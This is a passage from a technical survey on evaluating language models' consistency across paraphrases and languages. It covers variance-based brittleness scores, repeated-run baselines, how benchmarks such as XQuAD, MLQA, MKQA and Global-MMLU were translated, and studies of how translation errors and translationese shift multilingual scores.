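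In the table at the start of this section, the model got 7 of 12 entries right, so the total variance is 7/12 × 5/12 = 0.243. The values of pᵢ are 1, 2/3, 0 and 2/3. The item part is their average squared distance from 7/12, which is 0.132. The prompt part is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is 0 for questions A and C and 2/9 for B and D, so it equals 0.111. The two parts add up to 0.243, and the brittleness score is 0.111/0.243 = 0.46.

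For the two questions with rows 10 and 01, both values of pᵢ are 1/2. The item part is 0 and the prompt part is 0.25, so the score is 1, the highest possible. The score therefore reflects the changes in correctness between prompts, which the accuracy drop does not show.

However, the brittleness score is the prompt part's share of the total variance, so it can be high simply because the total is small. For example, a strong model might always get 98 of 100 questions right and get the other two right in half their variants. Its prompt part is 0.005 and its total variance 0.0099, so its score is 0.51. A weaker model might always get 40 questions right, always get 40 wrong and get 20 right in half their variants. Its prompt part is ten times larger, at 0.05, but its total variance is 0.25, so its score is only 0.20. The prompt part itself is therefore a better basis for choosing between the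 two models. The score is more useful for judging a benchmark, because it shows how much of the variation in results comes from the wording of the questions rather than the questions themselves.

### Two imagined models

Two extreme cases are useful for testing the measures. The first model gives the same wrong answer to every variant of a question. The second narrows each question down to the right answer and one wrong answer, then picks either with equal probability each time.

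| Measure | Always the same wrong answer | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0% | 50% |
| Accuracy drop and range | 0 | about 0 |
| Pairwise agreement | 100% | 50% |
| Semantic Coherence | 1 | (1 + s)/2, where s is the similarity of the two answers |
| RankC, ten candidates | 100% if the whole ranking stays the same | 68% if only the top two swap |
| XParaCon | infinite | roughly 2.6 to 3 |
| Brittleness score | undefined (0/0) | about 0.67 with three variants, near 1 with many |

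Both models appear perfectly robust when measured by accuracy drop. XParaCon also fails to detect the model that answers by coin toss. Averaging over eight option orders removes most of the random variation, so this model scores better than Llama-3.1-8B, which got 2.19 on RoParQ's general-knowledge questions.

Accuracy and pairwise agreement together are enough to distinguish the two models, but they can't show that the second model's answers are unrelated to the form of the question. The brittleness score is worse in this respect because it counts variation caused by the coin tosses as an effect of the prompt.

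### Why the same input has to be repeated

Giving the model the identical input several times shows how much its answers vary without a change in form. If repeated runs agree 98% of the time but different variants of the input agree only 80% of the time, the change in form has clearly had an effect. If both rates are 50%, it has had no measurable effect.

Romanou and colleagues' appendix extends the formula to cover this case. Let pᵢⱼ now be the probability that the model gets variant j of question i right if it answers that same input again and again. The variance then has three parts:

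- the item part, which is the variance between questions;
- the form part, which is how much pᵢⱼ varies between variants of the same question;
- the run part, which is the average of pᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢⱼ).

For the coin tosser, pᵢⱼ is always 1/2, so the form part is 0 and the run part is 0.25. With only one run per input, the last two parts can't be separated, so the prompt part contains both.

Repeated requests can produce different outputs even when the model is set to pick the most probable token each time, as several studies cited in *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) found. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in how original the outputs were, and run-to-run variation for 11%. For fluency, the shares were 4% and 34%. Factual questions leave much less room for variation than creative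 tasks, so these figures show that run-to-run variation can be large, but they don't estimate its size in question answering.

Averaging several runs also makes small effects easier to detect. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared pairs of models on the same questions and found that the noise from variation in a model's answers to the same question was typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Averaging removes much of the noise from varying answers. Wang compared different models, but the same statistics apply when comparing one model's results on two versions of a test.

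A second baseline can show whether one particular change matters more than others. Yang and colleagues changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a sentence changed 14.1% of the answers, so the 14.9% figure alone is not good evidence of gender bias. The same comparison would help in multilingual studies. If a model's answers in English and Spanish differ on 15% of questions, but its answers to two English paraphrases differ on 14%, the language has made little difference.

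Neither baseline corrects for faulty variants. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), which splits the variance in a similar way, explicitly assumes that all variants measure the same thing. Errors from faulty variants are counted in the variance attributed to form, and repeated runs can't remove them.

### Agreement as a test of understanding

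Some researchers use consistency to assess more than reliability. *Separating form and meaning* (Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes, 2023) proposed it as a test of whether a model understands a task. If you ask a colleague fluent in French and English whether a statement is true, you expect the same answer in both languages. A model whose answer depends on the language has presumably not grasped the meaning the two versions share.

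The philosophical background comes from Gottlob Frege, who distinguished in 1892 between what an expression refers to and how it presents that referent. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but someone who doesn't know this may say different things about them. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes, 2024), a longer follow-up, treats consistency as necessary for grasping meaning. Failing a consistency test therefore indicates a gap in a model's understanding, but passing it doesn't prove that the model understands.

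In the 2023 experiment, GPT-3.5 judged whether two sentences had the same meaning and whether one sentence followed from another, in English, German and Chinese. The model translated the inputs and instructions itself, so it should have treated both versions as equivalent. Its answers to the original and the translation agreed 63% to 86% of the time, depending on the task and language pair. Two runs on identical English inputs agreed 98% to 99% of the time, so random variation between runs explains very little of the disagreement between languages. Agreement also had little connection to the quality of individual translations.

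This is good evidence that the model's performance depended on the language, but it is less clear whether it shows a lack of understanding. On the second task, GPT-3.5 scored 71% in English and 60% on its own German translations. It may have been worse at German than at English, as many people are with a second language, without understanding the task any less in English.

Agreement between two answers does not establish that a model understands the question, because the answers may share an error. Ohmer and colleagues give the example of a model that names Marrakesh, rather than Rabat, as the capital of Morocco in both English and German.

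They argue that shared errors are better evidence than shared correct answers that a model uses the same knowledge in both languages. It could have learned a correct answer separately from English and German texts, but it is unlikely to make the same mistake twice independently. Their figures partly support this. On the first task, 67% of the model's English errors recurred in German. Unrelated errors would have recurred only 24% of the time, the model's overall error rate in German. But the overlap could have causes other than shared knowledge. Some items are harder in any language, and a yes/no question has only one wrong answer. Popular misconceptions, such as Sydney being the capital of Australia, also appear in texts in many languages.

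Correct answers to the same question in different languages may rest on different reasoning. In *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning problems in seven languages and compared the written reasoning between languages when both answers were correct. They split each text into steps and matched every step with the most similar one in the other language. Average similarity ranged from 0.50 to 0.63, on a scale where unrelated sentences score 0 and a sentence and its translation score 1. The order of the steps often differed too.

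Comparing embeddings of the whole response, much as Semantic Coherence does, gave higher scores, averaging 0.77 to 0.86. Of the quarter of pairs that this method rated most similar, 52% to 67% fell outside the top quarter when compared step by step. This share would be 75% if the two methods were unrelated. Bilingual annotators judged 60 English-Chinese and 60 English-Spanish pairs, and their judgements tracked the step-by-step comparison but not the whole-response one.

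Some of this difference would appear without any change of language. To check this, Sun and colleagues paraphrased questions in English for two of the models. The reasoning for the two English versions was more similar than the reasoning across languages in 272 of 337 cases, by an average of 0.09 on the same scale. They didn't repeat identical questions, so it is unknown how much of the remaining difference is run-to-run variation. Written reasoning also may not reflect how a model arrived at its answer, and a problem can be solved correctly in more than one way.

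Comparing the reasoning steps helps somewhat in finding shared errors, which agreement alone can't detect. Among pairs with the same answer, the quarter with the least similar steps contained 44% of the shared wrong answers, compared with 25% for a random quarter. Most of that advantage probably comes from difficulty, because hard problems produce both more varied reasoning and more errors. Among equally hard problems, the difference in step similarity between right and wrong answers was too small to distinguish from chance.

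## How a test set is carried into other languages

To find out whether a model answers a question differently in English and in Hindi, researchers need the same questions in both languages. They usually translate an English test. The amount of work depends on the task. A multiple-choice question is often only a few lines long, but an extractive question also needs a passage in every language.

### Tests with a passage

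The most direct method is to have professionals translate both the paragraphs and the questions. Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019) built XQuAD this way in *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, using 240 paragraphs and 1,190 questions from SQuAD and ten target languages, including Greek, Thai and Hindi. Where SQuAD had several gold answers to a question, they kept only the most frequent one. They marked that answer with special symbols in the English paragraph, and translators had to put the same symbols around the matching text in their translation.

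XQuAD has only 1,190 questions, so a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 2.6 points either way from the choice of questions. A comparison between two languages is more precise, because both scores come from the same questions.

*MLQA* avoids translating passages because translation is expensive and can produce unnatural text. Instead, it takes Wikipedia articles on the same topic in different languages and uses sentence embeddings to find sentences with nearly the same meaning. English and German had 5.4 million matching sentences, but only 1,340 sentences had a match in all seven languages, and many of those were the opening sentences of articles. *MLQA* therefore used sentences that matched in four languages, which left 385,396 to choose from.

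Crowdworkers then read the English paragraphs and wrote questions whose answers lay inside the matched sentence. Professional translators translated each question and marked its answer in the other language's paragraph. They could see the English answer, which helped them mark an answer with a similar amount of detail. Language experts reviewed 2% of the translated questions. The team dropped translators whose work was too poor and gave their questions to others.

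Matched sentences don't always contain the same facts. The translators found no answer for 6.6% of the questions in Vietnamese and 21.9% in German, and the team left these out. The finished test has 12,738 questions in English and between 5,029 and 6,006 in each of the other languages. Every question has an English version, but German and Hindi share only 1,593, less than a third of the questions in either language. A model's average scores in German and Hindi therefore come from mostly different questions. The paragraphs around the matched sentences also differ, so an answer may be easier to find in one language than in another.

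### Finding the answer span again

Human translators can keep track of the answer as they work, but developers who use translation software have to find it again in the translated passage. They can put markers around the answer before translating, like the quotation marks in the training data for *MLQA*. They can also translate the answer separately and search for the result in the translated passage. This often works for names and places, but a longer phrase may be translated differently on its own than in the passage.

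Word alignment avoids the second translation. An aligner is a program that links each word of a text to its counterpart in the translation. If the English answer is "severe chest pain" and the Spanish passage contains "dolor torácico intenso", the aligner links "severe" to "intenso" and "pain" to "dolor", so the Spanish answer runs from "dolor" through "intenso". Transferring an answer to the translated text this way is called span projection.

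*When Multilingual Models Compete with Monolingual Domain-Specific Models in Clinical Question Answering* (Lanz and Pecina, 2025) applies the method to hospital records, where it is particularly difficult. The source is emrQA, an English test set that asks for the evidence in a patient's record. For "Has the patient had allopurinol in the past?", the answer is an entry in a list of medicines, "Allopurinol 300 mg q.d." (once a day). Because "mg" and "q.d." occur throughout the list, an aligner can easily match them to the wrong entry.

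Lanz and Pecina first divided the records into paragraphs and translated them into six European languages, including Czech and Greek, with MadLad-3B, an open translation model. The model sometimes invented text when a passage was full of abbreviations and figures. To give it context, they added the sentence "Based on medical reports." to the end of each piece of text and deleted its translation afterwards. This improved the results in every language.

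They had no human annotations to check the projected answers against, so they projected each answer into the other language and then back into English. If both steps worked, the result was the original span. They measured how close it came with a score based on position. Let P be the share of the returned span that overlaps the original, and T the share of the original that the returned span covers. Then

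position match = 2 × P × T / (P + T).

If the aligner returns a span that contains the whole original but is twice as long, P is 0.5, T is 1 and the score is 0.67. If it returns "300 mg" from the wrong line of the list, the score is 0 even though the words are correct.

On questions about medication, 73% of the answers came back to English unchanged from Spanish and 42% from Greek, with the better of two aligners for each language. Most of the others were nearly right, since the average token F1 was 96% for Spanish and 88% for Greek. The check is stricter than necessary, because a correct Greek answer fails if the aligner makes a mistake mapping it back to English.

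To decide how many answers to discard, Lanz and Pecina ranked the training examples by position match, removed the worst in steps and trained mBERT on the rest. Removing about 15% gave better results than removing none, but removing more risked losing difficult but useful examples. For one version of the test set, they dropped the worst 15% in each language and kept only the questions that remained in all six.

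About 63% of the questions remained. If failures had been independent across languages, only 38% would have remained (0.85⁶), so the same questions tend to fail in several languages. Discarding them makes the test slightly easier. On the medication questions, mBERT's exact match in English rose from 32.7% to 34.6%, although the English text had not changed. Lanz and Pecina could not tell whether the discarded questions were harder or already had faulty gold answers in emrQA.

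### Tests without a passage

Open-domain and closed-book tests need a gold answer in every language but no translated passage. *MKQA* (Longpre, Lu and Daiber, 2021) began with 10,000 English questions that users had typed into a search engine. Five annotators independently searched the web for the answer to each question. An answer became a gold answer if at least two of them gave it, and one of the researchers settled the remaining cases. Annotators found a short answer for about two thirds of the questions. For the rest, a model should reply that there isn't one.

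MKQA has the same 10,000 questions in each of 26 languages, including English. The annotators linked answers where they could to entries in Wikidata, a free database that lists the names of people, places and things in many languages. The entry for Canberra contains both "Canberra" and "कैनबरा", so an evaluator can accept the Hindi name without translating it. Longpre and colleagues generated the usual ways of writing dates in each language. Professional translators translated the questions and supplied the names that Wikidata lacked.

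Longpre and colleagues also estimated that differences in users' geography or culture would make fewer than 4% of the answers wrong. For XLQA, Roh and colleagues put the share of locale-sensitive questions at more than 70%. The two tests don't contain the same questions, but the gap is large enough to cast further doubt on the XLQA figure.

TyDi QA takes the opposite approach and uses no translated questions. Native speakers wrote different questions in each of 11 languages without having seen the answers, and the gold answers are spans of Wikipedia articles that Google's search engine found. Longpre and colleagues grant that this makes the questions more natural and culturally authentic than translated ones, but object that nobody can tell why a model scores higher in one language than in another. The passages contain an answer to 69% of the questions in Arabic but only 22% in Korean, so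 a system that always replied "no answer" would be right 31% of the time in Arabic and 78% in Korean.

TyDi QA is a good test of whether a model can answer the questions that Korean speakers ask. It can't show whether changing the language of a question changes the model's answer, because its Korean and Arabic questions are not translations of each other.

### Multiple-choice tests

Multiple-choice tests are much easier to translate by machine, since the correct option keeps its letter and nobody has to find the answer span in the translated text. EU20 relies on machine translation alone. It consists of five English tests that DeepL, a commercial translation service, translated into 20 European languages (Thellmann, Stadler and Färber, *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, 2026). Four are multiple-choice tests, including MMLU and ARC, and the fifth, GSM8K, contains school maths problems.

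MMMLU is a far more expensive undertaking. OpenAI, which published it, had professional translators put MMLU into 14 languages.

Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2025), in *Global MMLU*, combined human and machine translation to cover 42 languages, including English. They took the translations for ten languages from MMMLU and used Google Translate for the remaining 31. Paid professionals then corrected some of the output in Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish, and volunteers did the same in eleven other languages, such as Czech and Amharic. The other 16 languages had no human correction.

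The volunteers edited about 362 questions per language, and the professionals 789. MMLU has some 14,000 questions, so around 97% of the questions in the volunteers' languages are unedited Google Translate output. The smaller Global-MMLU Lite is safer for comparing languages. It has 400 questions in each of 15 languages, and people translated or corrected the text in every language other than English.

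A question keeps its subject even when the translation is perfect. One MMLU question asks which statement about voting behaviour in the United States is inaccurate, and in Swahili it is still about American voters. Singh and colleagues had 200 annotators read 2,850 of the English questions, with at least three judging each one. They found that 28% required cultural or regional knowledge or familiarity with a dialect, and they labelled these questions so that evaluators can report scores on them separately. The questions that required regional knowledge were usually about North America.

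### Checking the translations

A test set the size of EU20 contains nearly 600,000 translated questions, far too many for people to read, so researchers rely mostly on automatic checks. One is a back-translation filter, like the one Roh and colleagues used. Another is quality estimation, in which a neural network takes the original and the translation and predicts how good the translation is. COMET is the best-known family of such networks, and some versions also compare the translation with a human translation.

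Thellmann and colleagues audited EU20 in three steps, starting with a check for structural damage. The correct option was numbered correctly in every language. However, in HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a text, 327 of the 10,042 questions had empty options in at least one language, apparently because DeepL handled sentence fragments poorly. In ARC, the translated versions used worked examples from a mix of easy and difficult questions, whereas the English version takes them from the same group as the question being tested. This makes scores with worked examples harder to compare between English and the other languages.

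The second step was to score every translation with xCOMET-XXL, a version of COMET whose scale runs from 0 to 1. In the third step, three language models marked words as mistranslated or badly phrased and rated the severity of each error. An error counted if at least two of the three models marked an error of the same kind and severity in the question.

| Test | Typical length in words | Typical xCOMET score | Questions judged free of errors |
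|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 27–44 | 0.97–0.98 | 73% |
| MMLU | 38–59 | 0.83–0.94 | 66% |
| TruthfulQA | 58–88 | 0.79–0.92 | 65% |
| GSM8K | 73–99 | 0.80–0.90 | 57% |
| HellaSwag | 112–183 | 0.42–0.65 | 19% |

The ranges cover the medians for the 20 languages. The type of test mattered more than the language, although German, Danish and Swedish did best overall and Latvian did worst. Most of the mistranslations impaired the meaning, from 74% in ARC to 88% in HellaSwag.

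Thellmann and colleagues attribute HellaSwag's poor results partly to its open-ended texts, which are harder to translate than standard exam questions. Length alone could explain most of the difference in the last column, since HellaSwag's texts are about four times as long as ARC's and have four times as many places for a mistake. If ARC's questions were that long and had the same error rate per word, only about 28% would be free of errors (0.73⁴). Either way, longer questions are more likely to contain an error, so translated tests with long texts need the most checking.

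The human-edited MMLU translations are the only human judgements the audit has to compare these results with, and one of its findings suggests caution. On 2,378 MMLU questions in five languages, DeepL's translations had a higher median xCOMET score than Global-MMLU's in every language. The Romanian scores were 0.93 and 0.88, which is plausible because volunteers had probably left most of Google's Romanian translation unchanged. But the German and Italian versions of Global-MMLU come from professional translators, and DeepL still scored 0.01 higher. DeepL's translations may really be that good, or xCOMET may be biased towards phrasing typical of translation software, and only human readers could determine which.

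Software can also help produce a better translation. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) describes a system that generates several translations of each question and ranks them. INSAIT, the Bulgarian institute that developed it, translated popular tests into eight languages, including Ukrainian and Greek, and reports higher quality than in existing translations. The evidence comes from automatic metrics and a language model acting as judge, so it has the same weakness as the EU20 audit.

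Reading the questions remains the most reliable way to check a test set. For *Test Set Quality in Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2025), Kranti, Bernier-Colborne and colleagues went through recent French and Telugu test sets by hand and found errors in both. Correcting the errors changed some models' scores by almost 10%. They recommend publishing test sets in numbered versions, like software, so that researchers can fix mistakes without confusing earlier results with later ones.

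### Choosing a method

Cost often decides how a test set is translated. XQuAD's translators produced 11,900 questions, about a fiftieth of what DeepL produced for EU20, and they also had to translate the passages. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024 with multilingual tests, which covered many tasks besides question answering. Human translators had worked on 13.2% of the tests, and Google Translate alone accounted for another 8.8%. The creators of 61.4% of the tests had used texts in their original language instead of translating.

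Natural questions and comparable scores are hard to get from the same test. Translating a test keeps scores comparable between languages, but the questions still reflect the concerns of the people who wrote them in English. Tests with local questions avoid this problem, though their scores are harder to compare across languages. CMMLU, for example, resembles MMLU but takes its questions from real Chinese exams.

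Wu and colleagues tried to measure how much a test loses when it is translated. They ranked 30 language models by their scores on several tests and compared the results with the models' ranking on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' replies. They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. For Chinese, CMMLU, a test written in Chinese, reached 0.68, while a machine translation of the English test MMLU reached 0.47. Wu and colleagues conclude that translating English tests is not enough and that local tests are crucial.

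The comparison is weaker than it looks because it covers only one language and 30 models, and the margin of error around 0.47 runs from roughly 0.14 to 0.71. CMMLU and MMLU also contain different questions, so the gap may have little to do with translation. Other results in the same study also suggest this. Global-MMLU, which has human translations and corrections, scored 0.49 in Chinese and was at most 0.03 ahead of the machine translation in the other four languages. The machine-translated ARC scored 0.82 in Chinese, well above CMMLU, while the professionally translated XQuAD scored only 0.11.

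The questions in a test evidently matter more for this correlation than who translated them. Chatbot Arena voters also judge replies to their own requests, many of them for help with writing, so agreement with their votes does not measure translation quality. CMMLU may still be the better choice for picking a model for Chinese users, but it cannot be used to measure the cross-lingual gap, because that requires the same questions in a second language.

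## Translation errors and traces in test sets

Translating a test can distort its scores in two opposite directions. An error that changes a question's meaning can lower scores, because a model that answers the original correctly may get the translation wrong. Even a translation without errors can carry traces of English, which linguists call translationese, such as English word order or literally translated idioms. A model trained mostly on English might recognise the English question behind these traces and score higher than it would on a question written from scratch by a native author.

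Both problems could affect much of multilingual testing. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) examined 51 recent benchmarks and found that 56% of the datasets were translations, counting each dataset once for every language it covers.

Lin, Liu and Li (2026), in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, put the two effects into one equation:

score on the translated test − score on an ideal native version = cue effect + error effect

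The cue effect is the gain in score from traces of English, and the error effect is the loss from changed meaning, written as a negative number. If a model would score 80% on the ideal version of the test set, and cues add 3 points while errors subtract 5, it scores 78%. It would also score 78% if there were no cues and errors subtracted 2 points.

An ideal test set would have the same content and difficulty as the translated one, in wording that shows no influence from English. No such test set exists, so the difference between a model's scores on the two versions is unknown. Even if one existed, comparing the scores would give only the combined effect of translation errors and traces of English.

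Native tests like TyDi QA are no substitute, because they contain different questions. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, ranked 29 models on translated MMLU and on native tests in five Nordic and Baltic languages. The two rankings agreed closely where the native test covered similar school subjects (a Kendall correlation of 0.89, where 1 means identical rankings) but much less where it covered facts about Sweden (0.51). The Swedish test also required written answers instead of multiple-choice ones. Differences like these would appear even if the translation were perfect.

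### Sentences translated apart

Some of the earliest evidence comes from natural language inference, a task related to question answering in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. XNLI, the standard multilingual test of this task, has 5,010 English test pairs. Professional translators translated the two sentences of each pair separately into 14 languages.

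*Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2020) showed that translation can reduce the number of words that paired sentences share. If both English sentences contain "car", a Spanish translator may correctly write "coche" in one and "automóvil" in the other. This matters because models of that time relied heavily on shared words as a sign that one sentence followed from the other. XLM-R, trained on the original English examples, answered "follows" for 32.4% of the English pairs, close to the correct third, but for only 27.0% on average in the other languages.

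Training XLM-R on a Finnish machine translation of the training data raised average accuracy outside English from 80.4% to 82.9% and hardly changed English accuracy, which narrowed the cross-lingual gap from 10.0 to 7.3 points. Finnish isn't one of XNLI's languages, so this taught the model nothing about the test languages, but it did accustom the model to sentences translated separately.

To find out whether the gain depended on translated text, Artetxe and colleagues had native speakers write 2,490 new pairs in Spanish and professionals translate them into English. The Finnish training data made no clear difference on the Spanish originals (81.1% against 81.0%) but raised accuracy on the English translations from 77.5% to 78.3%. They concluded that earlier researchers had overestimated the cross-lingual gap on XNLI by comparing original English with translated text in every other language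 and attributing the whole difference to language.

This loss doesn't fit the equation well, because the traces of translation lowered the score instead of raising it. This could happen even if every sentence was translated correctly, so it isn't safe to assume that a faithful translation can only help a model.

Artetxe and colleagues found a much smaller effect in question answering. Training on translated or back-translated data changed XLM-R's average F1 on MLQA by no more than half a point, and the best result on XQuAD was 79.5%, up from 79.0%. They attribute this to how people translated the tests. XQuAD's translators worked on the question and passage together, and MLQA's could see the sentence containing the answer, so the wording of question and passage stayed consistent. A small effect reappeared when software translated MLQA's questions and passages separately into English.

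### When professional translators get it wrong

XNLI also contains outright translation errors. In *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning*, Agrawal, Fazili and Jyothi (2024) had native speakers relabel 200 pairs in each of three languages. The new labels matched the official ones for 90.5% of the English pairs, 66.5% of the Hindi pairs and 60% of the Urdu pairs. In one Urdu pair, "a pretty scary day" had been translated as a beautiful day. Labels matched more often when Google Translate's versions replaced the professional translations, at 80% in Hindi and 71% in Urdu.

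Agrawal and colleagues report that replacing the professional translations reduced XLM-R's average cross-lingual gap from about 7 points to 2.7, but the smaller figure comes from text that Google had translated into the other language and then back into English, so the model was answering in English. A fairer comparison leaves the machine translations in the target language. Average accuracy outside English then rises from 81.7% to 84.7%, against 89.2% in English, a gap of 4.5 points. Some of the improvement may come from Google's more literal wording rather than from fewer mistakes.

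They checked *MLQA* in two languages, again by comparing human with machine translations. They translated the professional translators' Hindi and Vietnamese questions into English and compared the scores with those for English questions that software had translated into the same language and back. If the professionals had distorted the questions, their versions should have scored lower. For Hindi, both versions got an F1 of 78.4%. For Vietnamese, the professional versions got 74.9% and the machine versions 76.7%. The professionals therefore seem to have introduced few errors of meaning. The check doesn't cover the gold answers, and equal averages could hide a few bad items, but poor translation of the questions is an unlikely explanation for XLM-R's 12.6-point gap between English and Hindi on the same test.

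### How much an error costs

The largest estimate of the error effect comes from the DeepL translations in EU20. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) had professional linguists mark every error in 225 translated items, 25 in each of nine languages. The linguists also recorded how serious each error was and whether it affected meaning or only style.

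Some of the errors are easy to miss. In a French MMLU question about morality, the option "Wrong" became "Faux", which means "false", so a moral judgement turned into a factual one. In a Danish science question, a shorter stopping distance became a shorter stopping time. In a Slovenian question, two different options became identical. In a French medical question, a 14-year-old boy who had grown breasts became "cette patiente", a female patient, for whom the same symptom means something else.

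Other errors were already in the English text. One ARC question has "terrestrial plants" instead of "terrestrial planets", and the German translation repeats the mistake, so translation does not explain a model's failure on the German version.

Four language models and xCOMET-XXL also marked errors. GPT-5.2 came closest to the linguists, with an F1 of 0.55 for marking the same stretches of text. The others scored between 0.13 and 0.28.

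The researchers then took 651 translated items from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K and recorded whether each of eight language models had answered them correctly. A logistic regression estimated how much translation errors mattered:

P(correct) = σ(b₁T + b₂S + b₃E + c)

T is 1 if the translation contains at least one error, S is 1 if the English original has a fault, and E is 1 if the model solved the English original. The term c adjusts for the language, the test and the model, and σ converts any number into a probability. The regression includes E because some questions may be hard both to translate and to answer. Without E, the estimated effect of translation errors would include some of that difficulty.

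The model was 6 to 8 percentage points less likely to answer correctly when a translation contained an error, depending on which language model had marked the errors. Among items it had solved in English, the drop was 6 to 11 points. With xCOMET-XXL's annotations, the corresponding estimates were 4.6 and 6.2 points, the first only just distinguishable from zero. Faults in the English original lowered the chance of a correct answer by roughly 3.5 points, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

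GPT-5.2 found errors in 63% of the translated observations, with an average loss of 6.76 points. This amounts to a loss of about 4.3 points over the whole test (0.63 × 6.76). The figure is a rough average over several languages and tests, but it is as large as many reported gaps between English and other European languages.

The figure is less certain for two reasons. First, the automatic annotators hardly agreed on which translations contained any error, with an agreement of 0.04 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random annotation mistakes would usually make the estimated loss too small. But the estimate would be too large if the annotators tended to flag long or complicated questions, which may be harder to answer in a second language even when the translation is right. Second, as Thellmann and colleagues acknowledge, a regression of this kind shows an association and can't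 establish the cause.

They also predicted what each model would score if the translations had no errors. The predicted scores were about 1 to 4.6 points higher, and the ranking of the models stayed almost the same. The stable ranking gives some support for using a translated test only to choose between models, but less than it seems to. The regression uses a single value of b₁ for all eight models, which assumes that an error harms each of them to a similar degree, so removing the errors could hardly have changed the order.

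### What happened when researchers corrected the questions

A more direct method is to correct the translations and run the test again. Plaza, Melero and colleagues (2024) did this in *Spanish and LLM Benchmarks* with 1,194 MMLU questions on philosophy, American foreign policy and miscellaneous topics. They translated the questions into Spanish, once with Azure Translator and once with ChatGPT, and tested GPT-4 on both versions. Two experts then examined every question GPT-4 had answered correctly in English but not in Spanish, and corrected any faulty translations.

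One question asked which artist was an English landscape painter. The answer was John Constable, but Azure had translated his name as "Juan Alguacil" ("alguacil" is a Spanish word for a constable) and left the other three painters' names unchanged. GPT-4 chose one of those three. Another question asked what people meant by the "American multiplication table", an old phrase for the growth of the American population. Spanish has no equivalent phrase, so correcting the translation could not have fixed the question.

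GPT-4 failed 69 questions in the Azure translations that it had solved in English, and got 34 of them right after the corrections. In the ChatGPT translations, it failed 57 such questions and got 16 right after the corrections. Correcting the Azure translations would reduce the gap between English and Spanish from 4.0 to 1.2 points.

That reduction is probably too large, because the experts looked only at questions that GPT-4 had failed in Spanish. Plaza and colleagues point out that a second attempt at a failed question will sometimes succeed by luck. They could have measured this effect by giving GPT-4 the same faulty translations again. The experts also didn't correct faulty translations that GPT-4 had answered correctly, and correcting some of those might have lowered the Spanish score.

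Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, looked at MGSM, a set of 250 English school maths problems that professionals translated into ten languages. GPT-5 solved 97.6% of the problems in English but only 80.0% in French, a lower score than in Swahili. This is odd because there is so much French text online.

More than half of the French gap came from the way a widely used script read the answers. The script deletes commas, treats a full stop as a decimal point and drops any trailing zeros after it. It therefore reads "2.000", meaning two thousand, as 2, and the price "12,00" as 1200. With a script that handled these formats, GPT-5's French score rose to 90.0% with the same questions and model. Gemma 3 27B had a similar problem in Bengali because it often wrote its answers in Bengali numerals.

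The translations contained errors too. In the German version, "every second glass" at a reduced price had become every additional glass, and "5 less" had become "5 times less". A question about how many girls were not in the scouts had become one about how many were. The researchers corrected these errors and reworded 22 of the English problems, mostly to remove ambiguities. The table gives the gap to English at each stage, in percentage points.

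| Model and language | Original test | New answer script | New script and corrected questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, French | 17.6 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5, German | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 53.2 | 12.0 | 8.8 |
| GPT-5 Nano, Telugu | 17.6 | 15.2 | 7.6 |
| GPT OSS 20B, Swahili | 22.0 | 21.2 | 18.4 |

After the corrections, the gaps between languages almost disappeared for the strongest models. Scores in the best and worst languages differed by 1.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.6 for GPT-5 and 2.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of the three did best in English.

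The correction method makes that result look better than it should. Peter and colleagues had Gemini retranslate a question whenever most of the strong models failed it. If the models still failed the new version, the question was translated again or the original was reworded. A correct translation that the models failed because it was in Telugu would have been revised in the same way until they could solve it. The procedure can therefore hide real weaknesses of the strong models while removing translation errors. It also leaves those models so close to 100% that any remaining difference would be hard to see. Some of them may also have been trained on the English problems.

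These objections don't apply to the gain from the new script, and anyone can read the German errors. The smaller models' remaining gaps are also informative, because some of these models still struggled with questions that the procedure had made easy for strong models.

### Looking for English cues

Evidence for the cue effect is much weaker. Lin and colleagues tried to measure it in Chinese with several methods, mainly on 228 questions from the professionally translated MMMLU.

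One experiment translated the Chinese questions back into English and tested three GPT models on the originals and the back-translations, along with questions from Belebele, a reading test. The models scored 2.2 points lower on the back-translations, with an uncertainty range of 0.1 to 4.4. One model often returned no readable answer, and without it the difference was 1.5 points and could have been zero. Translating into Chinese and back also introduces errors, so the drop is at best an upper limit on the effect of cues.

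They also compared MMMLU scores with scores on INCLUDE, whose Chinese questions come from local exams. If English cues help models that learned mostly from English, those models should do relatively well on the translated test. The GPT models scored about the same on both. Two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen-Max, scored 7.8 and 12.5 points lower on the translated test, but a third, GLM-4.5, scored 4 points higher. The two tests cover different material, and Chinese models may simply be more familiar with Chinese exams.

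In the most promising experiment, a language model rewrote 119 of the translated questions in more natural Chinese while keeping their content fixed, and the researchers compared the scores before and after. If English cues had been raising scores, the rewriting should have lowered them. Instead, the average across five models rose by 2.5 points, with an error range of −1.7 to 7.1.

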